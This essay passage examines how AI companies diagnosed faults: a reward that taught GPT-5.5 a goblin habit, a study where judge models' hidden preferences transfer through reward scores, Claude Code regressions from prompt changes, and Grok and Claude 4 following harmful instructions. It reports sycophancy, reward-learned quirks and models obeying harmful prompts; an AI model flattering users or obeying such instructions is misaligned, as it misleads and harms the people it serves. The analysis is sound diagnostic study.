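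GPT-5.5 had started training before the investigators found the cause. Employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed the goblin references, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command for starting Codex without this instruction, for users who want "to let the creatures run free". The instruction therefore suppresses the habit without removing it from the model, much as DPO left GPT-2 able to write toxic text.

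### Whether the audit succeeded

The goblin case can also support dividing the training signal. The investigators traced an odd word to one reward, which they could remove while keeping the others. If OpenAI had trained a single reward model on overall preferences, the same comparison might have revealed a bias toward goblins but not which of the model's intended qualities it came from. With DPO, the investigators could have counted how often the word appeared in the preferred and rejected answers, but a separate reward would help more with habits that a word search cannot find.

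This is good evidence that a separate reward can help with diagnosis. The evidence on control is weaker, because OpenAI's account contains no results from a model trained after the company removed the reward and filtered the data. Both steps should make the habit less common, but the published figures don't show whether they did or which mattered more.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the kind of experiment that would settle such a question. The researchers gave judge models different preferences, for example for elephants or tigers, and used a judge's scores to train another model, which could pick up the judge's preference. They then had two judges score every answer and split the reward into a shared part c, the average of the two scores, and a trait part s, half the difference between them:

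r = c + α · s

If the judges give an answer 3.2 and 3.0, then c is 3.1 and s is 0.1. The reward is the first judge's score, 3.2, when α is 1, and the average, 3.1, when α is 0. In both set-ups the researchers tested, training with α at 0 removed the transfer, although the trait part accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the reward. Two set-ups showed no detectable change when the researchers replaced the scores with ranks, so a judge's slight preference can matter if it changes the order of the answers. Some effects were fragile, and one held with only one of three wordings of the judge's preference.

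The essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that OpenAI discovered the habit by luck, because it happened to take the form of a single noun that anyone could search for. A shift in how often a model uses its tools, or in how it interprets ambiguous requests, would be much harder to spot, and the essay suggests that such hidden effects are probably more common. That is plausible, but one case that people did notice is not enough to estimate how common they are. The sycophancy case supports the claim that such faults are harder to test for, because OpenAI's evaluations missed a fault that had no keyword. But that fault was severe enough to become clear within days of the release, whereas the milder goblin habit lasted for months.

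### Faults outside the weights

Anthropic gives a comparable account of Claude Code, a coding agent that consists of a Claude model and the software around it, including a system prompt and the code that manages the conversation. The company could change these parts separately. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, all outside the model's weights.

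| Change | Dates in 2026 | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found it less intelligent | Restored the higher default |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive | Corrected the code |
| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 3% drop on one evaluation | Removed the instruction |

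As with GPT-4o, the changes had passed the company's tests, including several weeks of internal testing for the instruction to write less. Combined with other changes to the prompt, that instruction made the agent worse at coding. Investigators identified it by ablation, removing one line of the prompt at a time and measuring the effect. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the launch, and one evaluation showed the drop in two different models. Anthropic could then delete only that instruction, whereas OpenAI had to withdraw its entire update.

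Having separate parts also helped with diagnosis, but the work was still slow. Anthropic could immediately confirm that the interface other companies use to access its models was unaffected, which pointed to the software around the model. But it began investigating in early March and resolved the last problem on 20 April. The three changes affected different groups of users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce internally, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause.

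xAI used ablation after a failure of its chatbot Grok in July 2025. In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company explains that a change to its code had brought back a set of old instructions, and that the change was live for 16 hours. A statement quoted by Willison (2025) identifies the lines responsible, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". An engineer can read and delete such a line, and can test the result without training anything.

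A missing piece of training data is harder to fix. While testing its Claude 4 models, Anthropic found that they often obeyed harmful instructions in system prompts. It then discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. In the passage quoted in *notes on claude 4 system card*, Anthropic says that it doesn't consider the omission the sole cause, and that it needed several changes to its fine-tuning to reduce the problem.

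### What companies choose to publish

In all of these accounts, companies describe their own failures, and outsiders can check little of what they report. Publicity may also affect what they publish and when. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), Wired reported the Codex instruction one day before OpenAI published its explanation. OpenAI might not have published the explanation so soon, or at all, without the press report, though the timing doesn't make it wrong.

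Users also disputed how complete Anthropic's account was. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code passed work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expected, which Anthropic's account does not address. Another user reported that the instructions to write less were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced the fix. These are all claims by individual users.

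No company ran a system with a different design alongside the one that failed. Anthropic and xAI could make narrower repairs than OpenAI, but they were also repairing different kinds of fault. Whatever the system's design, deleting a line from a prompt is easier than undoing the effect of a reward. It is also unclear whether a modular version of ChatGPT would have avoided the sycophancy. A separate filter could have blocked flattering answers, but OpenAI would have had to think of building one, and its launch process did not yet include a test for sycophancy.

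Published cases probably also make diagnosis look more successful than it is, because a company has more reason to write about a failure it has explained than about one it hasn't. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour sooner, whether or not it has explained or fixed the behaviour (Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). If the company also publishes its unsolved cases, outsiders could begin to count how often it finds a cause.
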